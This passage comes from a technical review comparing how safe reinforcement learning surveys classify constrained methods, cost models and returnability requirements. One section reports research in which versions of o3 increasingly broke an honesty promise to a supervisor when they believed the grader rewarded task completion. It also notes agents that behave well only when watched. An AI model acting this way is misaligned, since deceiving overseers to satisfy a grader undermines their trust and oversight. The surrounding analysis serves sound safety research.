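maximize over π:  E[ R(y, x) ]  subject to  C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response

This limit applies to every response, which corresponds to Wachi and colleagues' almost-sure cost per step if the whole response counts as one step. Dai and colleagues considered it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

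maximize over π:  E[ R(y, x) ]  subject to  E[ C(y, x) ] + d ≤ 0

They therefore constrain the expected cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier. They describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the control is loose because negative costs can offset positive ones, as in Brunke and colleagues' budget. For example, if nine responses in ten score −2 and the tenth scores 8, the model still meets the constraint for d = 1.

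After three rounds of training, the share of responses to the test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. When people compared pairs of responses, the model's Elo rating rose by about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights for combining reward and cost. Very high or low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

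Other researchers have extended the method. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that adding a cost model turns ordinary RLHF into a constrained MDP. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same formalism to models that also handle images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a probabilistic constraint.

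A learned cost can also be wrong. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used to compare all their training rounds classified about 86% of responses correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports cases in which the original type of cost model rated harmless responses as unsafe. It attributes these errors to the rankings, because the model has to give one response in each pair a higher cost even when both are harmless. This explanation seems incomplete, since the higher cost can still be below zero, which counts as safe, and the safety labels push both scores in that direction. Whatever the cause, a constraint based on such a model makes the agent avoid some harmless responses and can let harmful ones through.

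### When the agent learns what the grader wants

Even a cost model that is right about every training example cannot show why an agent behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to satisfy their *grader*, the automated process that scores them, instead of doing what users or developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that has learned to satisfy the grader acts identically to one that has learned to do what users or developers intend.

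To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models had learned about the grader. They generated thousands of documents about a fictional world, such as memos, news articles and research papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. Both copies then face the same test, so a difference in behaviour shows how much the grader's supposed preference matters.

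The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with somebody else's. If they described only a grader that likes a certain style of code, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, having trained one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. The method correctly identified each model's target on short programming tasks.

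They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
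| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The effect was not limited to promises. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences about programming style. The documents may have had side effects, because both early figures were well below the rate before this extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest. This does not explain the difference between the two copies, since both were trained on such text.

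Constraint-based schemes have no category for this problem. In a training environment where the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that follows the grader can have the same expected reward and cost, so both are inside the feasible set, whichever of the seven forms defines it. Leike and colleagues' absent supervisor problem is much closer, since its agent also behaves well only where good behaviour affects its score. Højmark and colleagues did not test constrained training, but a model could learn to satisfy a cost model in the same way.

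### The case for a separate cost

Ray and colleagues anticipated the objection that a designer who can get the reward wrong can also get the cost wrong. On this view, constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They replied that constraints complement methods for learning what people want, because those methods can learn a cost from human data as well as a reward. *Safe RLHF* later learned a cost this way.

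They also conjecture that dividing a specification into things to do and things not to do makes it easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies in any factory. Results from Dai and colleagues give this some support. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, but on only 62% of single overall preferences. The differences are modest, but they suggest that people judge requirements more consistently when they are separate.

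The stronger argument for a separate cost is that it can be tested. An engineer can check whether a robot falls in at most 1% of its runs without knowing how its designers weighed falls against delays. A building manager who reads the list of costs may also notice that the glass door is missing. A reward function could include penalties for the same harms, but it would not specify how many of each are acceptable.

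Such tests can miss violations that occur under conditions they don't cover. For example, counting recorded violations would not expose an agent that behaves well only when someone is recording. But once a requirement such as honesty is explicit, researchers can vary the conditions and check whether the agent still meets it, as Højmark and colleagues did.

### What alignment framings leave vague

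Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none. They wrote in 2017 that formal verification had yet to be developed for deep reinforcement learning. Their scheme and the other alignment framings have nothing like Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety, so safe exploration can include both a filter with a proof of safety and a penalty without one.

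The schemes also leave out practically important differences between constraints. Under bounded exploration, for example, Amodei and colleagues group methods that keep actions reversible with methods that limit the probability of a disaster and methods that satisfy a safety constraint with high probability. A reader of these schemes alone would learn that exploration should be safe, but not whether this means one accident in a hundred runs, a small average cost or no accidents at all.

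The hidden performance function, R*, has a similar weakness, because it combines the task and its safety in one number. In the absent supervisor example, crossing the yellow tile scores 14 under R*, and the long path scores 40. If the long path took 40 moves instead of 10, it would score only 10, and crossing the tile would count as the correct behaviour. Leike and colleagues avoid this by making the safe path in their grids short enough to score higher. A constraint against stepping on the tile would rule out crossing it, however long the safe path was.

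*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that aim to provide safety guarantees for AI systems. They have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier. The first two closely resemble the system model and constraint functions of Brunke and colleagues. The verifier can only check the effects that the specification covers, so someone still has to write down the common-sense constraints that Amodei and colleagues thought too numerous to list.

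## Where the schemes place the same method differently

The surveys by García and Fernández (2015), Brunke and colleagues (2022), Zhao and colleagues (2023) and Wachi and colleagues (2024) overlap in the methods they cover, but they often classify the same method differently.

Seven methods make good test cases. Three are familiar: Geibel and Wysotzki's error-state risk, constrained policy optimization, and the 2026 method by Vignola and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it meets the constraint in all of several sampled models. The other four correct the agent's actions one at a time:

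- The *safety layer* of Dalal and colleagues predicts the cost of each action with a learned linear model, and moves an unsafe action to the nearest one that the model considers safe.
- Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, introduced *RL-CBF*, which corrects actions with a control barrier function.
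- *Conservative Safety Critics* (CSC), by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, trains a safety critic to overestimate the risk of failure, and redraws any action the critic rejects.
- Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave the agent a second policy that takes over when a critic rates an action as too risky.

In the table, plain entries come from the surveys, and entries in italics are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

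| Method | 2015: what changes | 2022: safety level | 2023: when each step is safe | 2024: constraint and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-state risk | Objective (weighted sum of return and risk) | *Level I* | *Outside the scheme* | *Expected visits to unsafe states* |
| Constrained policy optimization | *Objective (constrained)* | Level I | *Outside the scheme* | Expected total cost; no guarantee |
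| Safety layer | *Exploration* | Level I | During training | Almost-sure cost per step; safe during and after training |
| RL-CBF | *Exploration* | Level II | After convergence | Almost-sure cost per step; safe during and after training |
| CSC | *Objective (constrained)* | Level I | After convergence | Expected total cost; no guarantee |
| Recovery RL | *Exploration* | Level I | During training | Expected visits to unsafe states; no guarantee |
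| Vignola and colleagues | *Objective (constrained)* | *Level I* | *Outside the scheme* | *Expected total cost; safe during training* |

The 2015 survey came out before six of the seven methods, so it could not classify them. Its exploration branch includes a method by Geramifard and colleagues that checks single actions, so the safety layer, RL-CBF and Recovery RL fit there too. CSC also filters actions, but it belongs in the objective branch because it limits the policy's expected cost as well. The safety layer's 2022 level is that of the chapter in which it appears.

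The surveys differ most on safety during training. The 2022 column below comes from the appendix by Brunke and colleagues, which records whether each method satisfies its constraints while it learns.

| Method | 2022 appendix | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | Yes | Not classified | No |
| Safety layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RL-CBF | Yes | No | Yes |
| CSC | Yes | No | No |
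| Recovery RL | No | Yes | No |

The safety layer is the only method that all three surveys classify the same way, although Zhao and colleagues list no formal guarantee for it. Some of the disagreements arise because the surveys address different questions, some because they apply different standards to guarantees, and some because an entry is wrong.

### Different questions

Geibel and Wysotzki's method changes category although its central quantity stays the same. García and Fernández write the risk of a policy as

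ρ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̄ₜ ]

where r̄ₜ is 1 if the agent enters an error state at step t and 0 otherwise. In the 2024 survey, the same sum reappears as a constraint:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ ∈ U} ] ≤ d

The two sums are equal if U is the set of error states and a run ends at the first error. If the run continues, the second sum also counts every further step in an unsafe state. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the second sum too, and they also assume that a run ends at the first violation.

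The 2015 survey classifies the method by its weighted sum, whereas the 2024 scheme would classify it by the risk limit that the sum is meant to enforce. Both classifications are correct, but a designer cannot treat a weighted penalty and a constraint as interchangeable, because they do not always lead to the same policy.

In one direction the match is exact. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return and C(π) its expected cost, and suppose that π* has the highest value of J − λC for some penalty λ of zero or more. Any policy π that costs no more than π* then satisfies

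J(π) ≤ J(π*) − λ( C(π*) − C(π) ) ≤ J(π*)

so π* is also the best policy under a limit of C(π*). Every penalty therefore solves the constrained problem for some limit, though perhaps not the limit the designer had in mind.

Conversely, the best choice under a limit may not be the best under any penalty. Suppose the corridor has a third route, with an average return of 12 and a fall in 1% of runs. If the limit is 0.01 and the robot may not choose between routes at random, this route is the best choice, since the wide one returns 11 and the short one breaks the limit. But no penalty λ makes it score highest, because it beats the short route only if λ is above 264 and the wide route only if λ is below 100.

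Geibel and Wysotzki's heuristic would miss this route and yield a return of 11 instead of 12. Raising the weight on the return has the same effect as lowering λ, so the robot would keep to the wide route until λ fell to 182 and then switch to the short one, which exceeds the limit.

Letting the robot choose at random closes the gap. The earlier coin toss between the short and wide routes returns more (12.82) at the same 1% risk, and a penalty of 182 makes it optimal. In a finite problem, if the robot may randomize and some policy stays strictly below the limit, some penalty always makes the constrained solution optimal. But other policies may tie with it under that penalty, including ones that break the limit.

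The penalty and the constraint lead to the same policy without such help when a single policy is best under the penalty and its risk exactly equals the limit. If the third route averaged 13.5, it would be the best choice under every penalty between 114 and 250, and under a limit of 0.01. An engineer can find out whether a penalty is enough by estimating the return and risk of the candidate policies.

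A similar difference explains the apparent conflict over how strict constrained methods are. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that these methods "must fulfill all the given constraints", and added that a constraint may allow a fixed probability of violation. In 2022, Brunke and colleagues placed expected-cost constraints at the weakest of their three levels. The 2015 statement describes which policies count as solutions and the 2022 levels describe what happens at each step of a run, so both can apply to the same case, as they do to the coin-tossing robot.

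The 2015 statement is false if read as a claim about algorithms, because constrained policy optimization ended training well above its limit in the tests by Ray and colleagues. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know whether it concerns the problem, its exact solution or the policy that a program produced.

Vignola and colleagues prove a limit on their method's expected cost. By the formula for the 2022 levels, this limit is Level I, which Brunke and colleagues describe as encouraging constraint satisfaction. A penalty with no proven guarantee gets the same level. The levels rank what a limit covers, but a designer also needs to know how certain it is that the limit will hold.

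### Different standards for a guarantee

For a single constraint, the safety layer's correction is a short formula. Let the model predict a next cost of c̄(s) + g(s)·a for action a in state s. The nearest action that keeps this prediction within the limit d is

a − max{ 0, ( c̄(s) + g(s)·a − d ) / ‖g(s)‖² } g(s)

Suppose the cost is the robot's distance past the edge of the stairs, and the robot stands half a metre before the edge. The model predicts that the robot will move a metres per step at speed a, so c̄ is −0.5, g is 1 and d is 0. If the policy outputs 0.8, the layer subtracts 0.3 and the robot stops at the edge. On a polished floor it might travel 10% farther than predicted, which would put it 5 centimetres past the edge.

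The 2024 survey counts this correction as a guarantee, but Zhao and colleagues object that its assumptions of linearity fail in most real systems. Both entries can be right, because the correction is safe if the linear model is accurate and may be unsafe otherwise. The disagreement is about whether a guarantee should count when its assumption is usually false.

Someone with a particular robot could decide which entry to rely on by measuring the model's error. If the robot never travels more than 10% farther than predicted, the designers can restore the guarantee by restricting the robot to 0.45 metres per step at that distance. Without such a bound on the error, the 2023 entry is safer to rely on.

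Three surveys describe the safety guarantee of constrained policy optimization differently. Brunke and colleagues write that its updates guarantee near constraint satisfaction at each iteration. Zhao and colleagues mention it as a representative method with a worst-case guarantee on cumulative violations, but leave it out of their table. Wachi and colleagues record no safety guarantee for it.

These descriptions seem to apply different standards to the same theory, which bounds how far a new policy can exceed its limit. If the limit is 0.01 falls per run and the bound permits an excess of 0.05, a robot that falls in 6% of runs is consistent with the theory. This bound is useful to someone who wants to know whether updates can go badly wrong, but not to someone who has promised at most one fall in a hundred runs. Calculating the bound for the actual task and comparing it with the limit would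 show which description fits. Ray and colleagues measured overruns, which is a reason to make this comparison before relying on the word "near".

CSC builds on constrained policy optimization and has the same problem. A second problem is that its critic must overestimate the risk of every action. The agent redraws actions until the critic accepts one, which gives the same probabilities as masking the rejected actions. Brunke and colleagues write that CSC provably improves the policy safely at each iteration, while Zhao and colleagues warn that an imperfect critic weakens the guarantee.

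Researchers could also check this by grouping the accepted actions by the critic's estimate and comparing each group's estimated risk with its actual failure rate. If actions with an estimated risk of 5% led to failure 8% of the time, the critic would be underestimating the risk and the guarantee would be unfounded.

The surveys also classify CSC and Recovery RL in opposite ways, although both methods reject actions with a learned critic. Of the two, the 2022 appendix credits only CSC with satisfying constraints during learning, which fits the proof that Brunke and colleagues mention. The 2023 survey puts only Recovery RL under safety during training, even though it describes CSC as a method for safe exploration during training. This is probably because Recovery RL trains its critic on recorded violations before the agent acts, whereas CSC trains its critic together with the policy. Zhao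 and colleagues note that the action-correcting methods in their training group usually have prior knowledge.

That explanation does not work for RL-CBF, which starts with a model of the robot and still appears under safety after convergence.

### Mistaken placements

Cheng and colleagues describe the robot's motion as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ) + g(sₜ)aₜ + d(sₜ)

Here f and g form a known model, which may be poor, and d is the part the agent has to learn. A Gaussian process estimates d along with a margin of error. At every step, a filter adds the smallest correction to the learner's action that ensures

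h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ)

for every value of d within the margin. The barrier function h is zero or more in the safe set, and η, between 0 and 1, determines how much of h the robot may use up in one step.

By their Theorem 2, the robot stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ if such a correction exists in every safe state. This holds for the controller used in each training iteration, not just the final one.

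The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. In one experiment, the agent had to keep a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. In the other, it drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least two metres from its neighbours. The agents with the filter never left the safe set in either task. Without the filter, the same learning algorithms severely violated the pendulum's limits and had collisions in almost every trial with the cars.

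In the car task, one of the two filtered agents never learned to drive well but remained safe throughout. The method can keep an agent safe without convergence, so it does not belong where the 2023 scheme puts it, in a group defined by safety after convergence.

The placement also contradicts Zhao and colleagues' definitions, which list control barrier functions as the typical tool for one type of safety during training. They put a similar filter, the probabilistic version of the safe set algorithm based on a Gaussian process, in the training group. That filter learns its model from recorded data beforehand, while RL-CBF updates its model between episodes. This difference may have led to the mistake, but the theorem allows for the updates.

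Wachi and colleagues get the timing right but place RL-CBF under a form that requires safety with probability 1. Cheng and colleagues claim that guarantee only when the dynamics have no uncertainty. They also assume a valid safe set is given, and they admit that such a set is hard to compute.

If the motors are too weak to make the full correction, the theorem guarantees only that the robot stays within a larger set, in which h may fall to −ε/η, where ε is the largest shortfall in the condition. If h is the distance to the stairs in metres, a shortfall of 0.05 with η at 0.5 means the robot may go 10 centimetres past the edge and fall without violating the guarantee.

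Cheng and colleagues give two standard deviations as an example of a margin with 95% confidence (1 − δ = 0.95). This is correct for one state at a time, but like any per-step probability, it gives a weaker assurance over a whole run.

With this margin, the proof therefore supports a probability for each step better than one for a whole run. Brunke and colleagues put RL-CBF in Level II, which is defined by a probability for each step, so their placement is the most accurate of the three published. A wider margin that covered all states at once would justify a probability for the whole run.

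The original Recovery RL paper supports the 2024 entry. Thananjeyan and colleagues limit the expected discounted number of violations and say that their problem corresponds exactly to a CMDP with binary costs. They argue that the recovery policy protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery actions lower the risk. They claim guarantees like those of earlier control methods only under additional assumptions, such as known dynamics.

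Discounting can also delay the recovery policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain fall has a risk of 0.28 when it is twelve steps ahead and 0.31 when it is eleven steps ahead. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy doesn't take over until eleven steps before the fall, which may be too late for a heavy robot on a slope. Without discounting, the critic would estimate the actual probability of a violation, so a certain fall would have a risk of 1 at any distance.

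In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL traded off successes against constraint violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and on a physical robot it did so three times more efficiently. This measure would make little sense if the agent never violated its constraints, so Recovery RL does not meet Zhao and colleagues' definition of methods for safety during training, even though it is designed for that purpose.

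Their statement that violations are "inevitable" overstates the risk. They infer it from the lack of any guarantee that the critic is right, but this shows only that violations are possible. A critic trained on good data might prevent all of them on an easy task.

The critic learns from recorded constraint violations, which people may have staged under supervision or the robot may have committed during earlier tasks. A count of violations from the first step of training would show how often they happen only if it also reported those in the recorded data. If the delivery robot needs 50 recorded falls before it can train without falling, a count that begins with its first training run will leave out all 50.

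## What the schemes stopped covering or never covered

Three ideas in García and Fernández's scheme have no place in some later surveys: *returnability* (the requirement that an agent can always get back to its starting state), outside knowledge, and risk-sensitive objectives. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) still gave returnability a central role. It reviewed 18 algorithms, some from reinforcement learning and some from neighbouring fields in which an algorithm chooses which experiment or simulation to run next. The table shows how later surveys treated each idea.

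| Survey | Outside knowledge | Risk-sensitive objectives | Returnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández, 2015 | Most of one of the two branches | A group of their own | One type of constraint |
| Kim and colleagues, 2021 | A column for whether a method needs a safe starting point | A limit on variance, in passing | Part of the definition of safety |
| Brunke and colleagues, 2022 | The known parts of the model, cost and constraints | A group of their own | One approach to safe exploration |
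| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | A column of assumptions | Left to other surveys | A condition inside one method |
| Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | No category | Set aside at the start | Named among the formulations left out |
| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026 | A mention under an open problem | Listed, then mostly set aside | A mention under an open problem |

### Outside knowledge as an assumption

Wachi and colleagues describe the 2015 survey by listing its four groups of optimization criteria. They don't mention its exploration branch, which includes demonstrations and teacher advice, so readers who learn about the older scheme from them miss half of it.

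The methods still depend on outside knowledge, but most later surveys treat it as an assumption. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, all four methods for Markov decision processes need at least one starting point that the designers know to be safe. Two of them, SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP, also appear in Wachi and colleagues' main table, which marks them as safe during training. That table has no column for what the designers must supply, so it doesn't show that this safety depends on a known safe starting point.

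The 2015 survey also included a teacher taking over the controls as one way of preventing accidents. Kushwaha and colleagues mention mentors only briefly, under the open problem of training an agent with no violations, or a provably limited number, "without relying on a human in the loop". Removing the human is a sensible research goal because constant supervision is expensive. But an engineer with one robot and a week to train it may still prefer a person with a joystick, and will find far more such methods in the 2015 survey.

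### Risk-sensitive objectives

Kushwaha and colleagues give several pages of examples of limits on variance and conditional value at risk, from investment portfolios to hospital treatment and power grids. For the rest of the survey, they largely assume expected-cost constraints because risk measures typically violate the linear structure that the classic theory of CMDPs relies on.

Wachi and colleagues' seven problems don't account for how much returns vary, which matters when a low return is itself the harm. Suppose two delivery robots never have an accident. One earns 10 every day, and the other earns 20 or nothing with equal probability. Both have zero cost and the same expected return, so none of the seven problems distinguishes them, even if a day without income would bankrupt the owner.

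If the state includes the day's earnings so far, a designer can recover part of what is missing by assigning a cost of 1 whenever a day ends below 5. The expected cost is then the probability of a bad day, which an ordinary constraint can limit. That probability is 0 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second.

### Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement

Many exploration algorithms give the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar states. Their guarantees usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems are not ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its landing pad.

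Suppose the delivery robot finds a loading dock. It can roll off the dock into a yard but can't climb back up. The only other way into the building is a door that the robot believes is 80% likely to be unlocked. If the door is locked, it stays locked, and the yard is a state the robot can never leave.

The requirement imagines that the robot starts from its home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy until its operators recall it, perhaps because its battery is low. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

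E[ B ] ≥ δ

where B is 1 if the robot gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers all the models of the building that the robot considers possible, as well as chance events on the way out and back. A robot recalled from the yard gets home in the 80% of cases in which the door is unlocked, so rolling off the dock is acceptable at δ = 0.75 but not at δ = 0.9. A level of 1 is the strictest, and 0 removes the requirement. (Gu and colleagues describe the scale the other way round.)

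Moldovan and Abbeel also explain why some simpler definitions fail. Labeling each state as safe or unsafe, for example, is not enough, because safety has to be a property of policies. Suppose one end of the dock is slippery, and the robot has a 2% chance of sliding into a pit each time it passes. A trip out and back takes two passes, so the robot gets home with a probability of 96%. Over two trips, the probability falls to 92%. At δ = 0.95, the robot may therefore make the trip once but not twice, although both plans visit the same states.

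Averaging the possible models into one doesn't work either. In the average model, the yard door opens on 80% of attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get in. Having some way home in every possible model is also not enough. If the yard has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot can't tell which is which, any return policy has only an even chance of getting it home.

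Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for the general case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test. They go back to the average model, but they subtract a correction for each action whose effect is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σₛ′ E[ min( 0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Here P is the transition probability in one possible model and p is its average over all of them. For the yard door, the correction is −0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25, so the total correction is −0.4, and the test estimates the robot's chance of getting home at 60% instead of the true 80%. The estimated risk of getting stuck is therefore twice its true value, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in one of their examples.

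The algorithm then solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy and v(s), the credited chance of getting home from each state s. Next, it solves a constrained MDP to find the exploration policy with the largest bonus among those that pass the test. The robot updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation after every step. If it sees through a window that the yard door is open, the correction for the door drops to zero and the yard becomes safe to explore.

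They tested the method in simulation on a 2-by-1-kilometre map of Mars, with a rover that could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Without the requirement, the rover quickly got stuck in a crater and learned very little after that. Over 15,000 steps, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain with δ = 0.98 as it did without the requirement, and about eleven times as much with δ = 0.70. A rover that relied on the average model without corrections did as badly as the unrestricted one, even at δ = 0.98.

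Returnability is an incomplete definition of safety, since a robot can injure someone and still be able to drive back to where it started. Read strictly, it can even forbid the task. A delivery robot's state includes whether it still holds the parcel, so after the delivery it can never return to exactly its starting state. Designers have to decide which parts of the state the robot must be able to restore.

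### How returnability lost its place

In 2015, García and Fernández listed returnability as one way to restrict the set of allowed policies, alongside limits on the return and its variance. Researchers soon combined it with other limits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced SafeMDP, a method for agents, such as rovers, that are not told in advance which moves are safe. SafeMDP allows only moves known to satisfy a safety constraint. It also gives returnability guarantees similar to those of Moldovan and Abbeel, with less computation. Kim and colleagues observed that the 2015 survey had treated returnability and safety constraints as separate approaches, whereas three of the newer methods used both.

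Later schemes had no good place for methods that combine recoverable exploration with constraint satisfaction. Brunke and colleagues present the two as alternatives. Zhao and colleagues describe both, but only as parts of how SafeExpOpt-MDP works. That method moves only to states that are safe even if its predictions are as wrong as they could be, that it can reach in one step from a safe state, and from which it can return to a safe state.

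Wachi and colleagues list SafeMDP and SafeExpOpt-MDP under the problem that requires the cost at every step to stay within a fixed limit almost surely. The formula for that problem does not require the agent to be able to return from the states it visits. If standing in a yard has zero cost, a robot that stays there until its battery dies satisfies the formula at every step. Anyone who implemented the formula as printed, without reading the original papers, could send a rover into a crater that looks harmless but that it cannot leave.

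It would have been possible to include returnability, at least approximately. If 1 − γ is the chance of a recall at each step, the stricter test is equivalent to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( (1 − γ)(1 − v(sₜ)) − γσ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≤ 1 − δ

which is a limit on an expected total cost in the average model. Like the survey's conservative approximations, it allows only policies that also meet the original requirement.

Kushwaha and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper for the study of "absorbing traps" that an agent should avoid forever. This description goes back to treating returnability as a label on states, which the 2012 paper argued against.

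### Irrecoverable loss and learned reversibility

Kim and colleagues call a choice unsafe if it causes an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to someone's life. They separate safety constraints from feasibility constraints, such as design requirements, which a solution can violate without serious consequences. A CMDP doesn't make this distinction, so a late parcel and an injured visitor can both enter it as costs. Their definition also allows a limited number of failures, though the limit is often zero. For example, a laboratory with five identical test rigs might be willing to break two.

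Their scheme assumes that the designers can say which losses are irrecoverable. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) had the agent learn which actions it can reverse. After taking action a in state s, the agent checks whether it returns to s within K steps. It then moves an estimate Φ(s, a) a little towards 1 if it returned and towards 0 if it didn't, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from its reward for the action. A separate rollback mechanism returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

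On a grid with a cliff, the complete method reduced falls from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. The reversibility estimate does not seem to have contributed to this reduction. On its own, it led to 2.4 falls per episode, slightly more than ordinary Q-learning, while the rollback on its own did as well as the complete method.

The results also look better than they are. The published returns are possible only if undone steps carry no penalty. In a second task, a simulated taxi, ordinary Q-learning made about 110 illegal pick-ups or drop-offs per episode. The complete method recorded only 0.07 per episode, but also 111.5 rollbacks, which suggests that the agent attempted about as many illegal moves as before and the rollbacks erased them. Rollback is possible in a simulator, but it can't undo a real robot's fall down a staircase.

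The cliff grid isn't a good test of irreversibility, because a fall there subtracts 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. An agent that learns from its own returns gets evidence of a mistake only after making it, which is too late if the mistake is irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent avoids this by considering whether it can get back before it moves, but it needs reasonable initial beliefs about the terrain.

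### Who supplies the constraint

The constraint-based schemes, including Wachi and colleagues' seven forms, apply only once someone has written the constraint. Some methods leave less for designers to specify. SafeMDP learns from measurements which moves are safe, but its designers still choose what to measure and where the limit lies. Kim and colleagues list estimating an unknown limit as an open question. AutoCost, a method that Zhao and colleagues review, uses an evolutionary search to find a small neural network that serves as the cost function. Agents trained with the resulting costs had no violations after convergence. But the search can only favour cost functions that prevent violations if someone has already defined a violation, so it produces a better training signal for a known constraint.

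People can also convey a constraint by demonstrating the task. The 2015 scheme covered demonstrations as a form of outside knowledge, but there they shaped the policy instead of the constraint. Suppose a person drives the delivery robot to the office 20 times and always takes the wide route, although the short one earns more reward on average. An agent that knows the rewards can infer that the person is avoiding something on the short route. It can't infer how strict the limit is, because a driver who never chooses at random would take the wide route whether the limit was 1% or zero. And if no sensible route goes near the glass door, the agent can't tell whether the door is dangerous or just out of the way.

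Feedback can cover situations that nobody would demonstrate, but it introduces its own errors, such as the misjudged answers in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. The 2026 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* relaxes the assumption further because its agent infers the limit as well as the cost. But a policy can satisfy an inferred constraint perfectly and still violate the one people intended.

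### Hidden states and several agents

Most of the schemes also assume that the agent knows what state it is in. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safety under partial observability as largely an open problem and outline two possible requirements. The agent might have to be safe in every state consistent with its observations, or only with high probability given its beliefs. Suppose the robot's camera can't show clearly whether a glass door is open, and the robot puts the chance at 90%. Under the stricter requirement, it can't go through while any doubt remains. If the requirement is 95% instead, it can go through once a second look raises its confidence to that level.

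The locked yard door is a similar case, since the robot can't see the lock. Moldovan and Abbeel would treat the lock as uncertainty about the model, so their method already handles some hidden facts, as long as those facts don't change.

Apart from the reviews by Gu and colleagues and Kushwaha and colleagues, the surveys cover little work on systems with several agents. These systems are difficult because many safety conditions depend on all the agents at once. A robot may have a clear route home until another robot parks in the doorway, so neither can guarantee returnability by checking only its own actions.

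### Which omissions mislead

A narrow scope has advantages. Kushwaha and colleagues defend their focus on expected costs by saying it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theoretical tools. Wachi and colleagues keep the objective fixed, which lets them state exact relations between constraints. Not all of their theorems hold under their own definitions, but the definitions are precise enough for readers to find that out. The 2015 category of methods that "reduce or prevent" undesirable situations is too vague to check in this way.

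Leaving out risk-sensitive objectives seems mostly harmless, because the surveys that do so say so, Zhao and colleagues tell readers where else to look, and a designer can often express the risk as a cost. The thin coverage of multiple agents is also easy to notice, because engineers know when they are working with more than one robot. Hidden states are easier to miss, because the formulas use the same letter for a state the agent knows and one it has only estimated from a blurred image.

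The treatment of returnability is more misleading, because the 2024 survey lists methods under a formula that omits part of what they guarantee. The survey also has no column for outside knowledge, so a reader can't tell that "safe during training" depends on a safe starting point. Readers would discover either omission only by checking the original papers or another survey.

A survey of algorithms can reasonably take the constraint as given, but this is the most serious omission for anyone using the scheme as a guide to the whole field. Someone has to identify a hazard, such as the glass door in the corridor, before choosing among the seven forms, and none of the forms depends on how well they did so.
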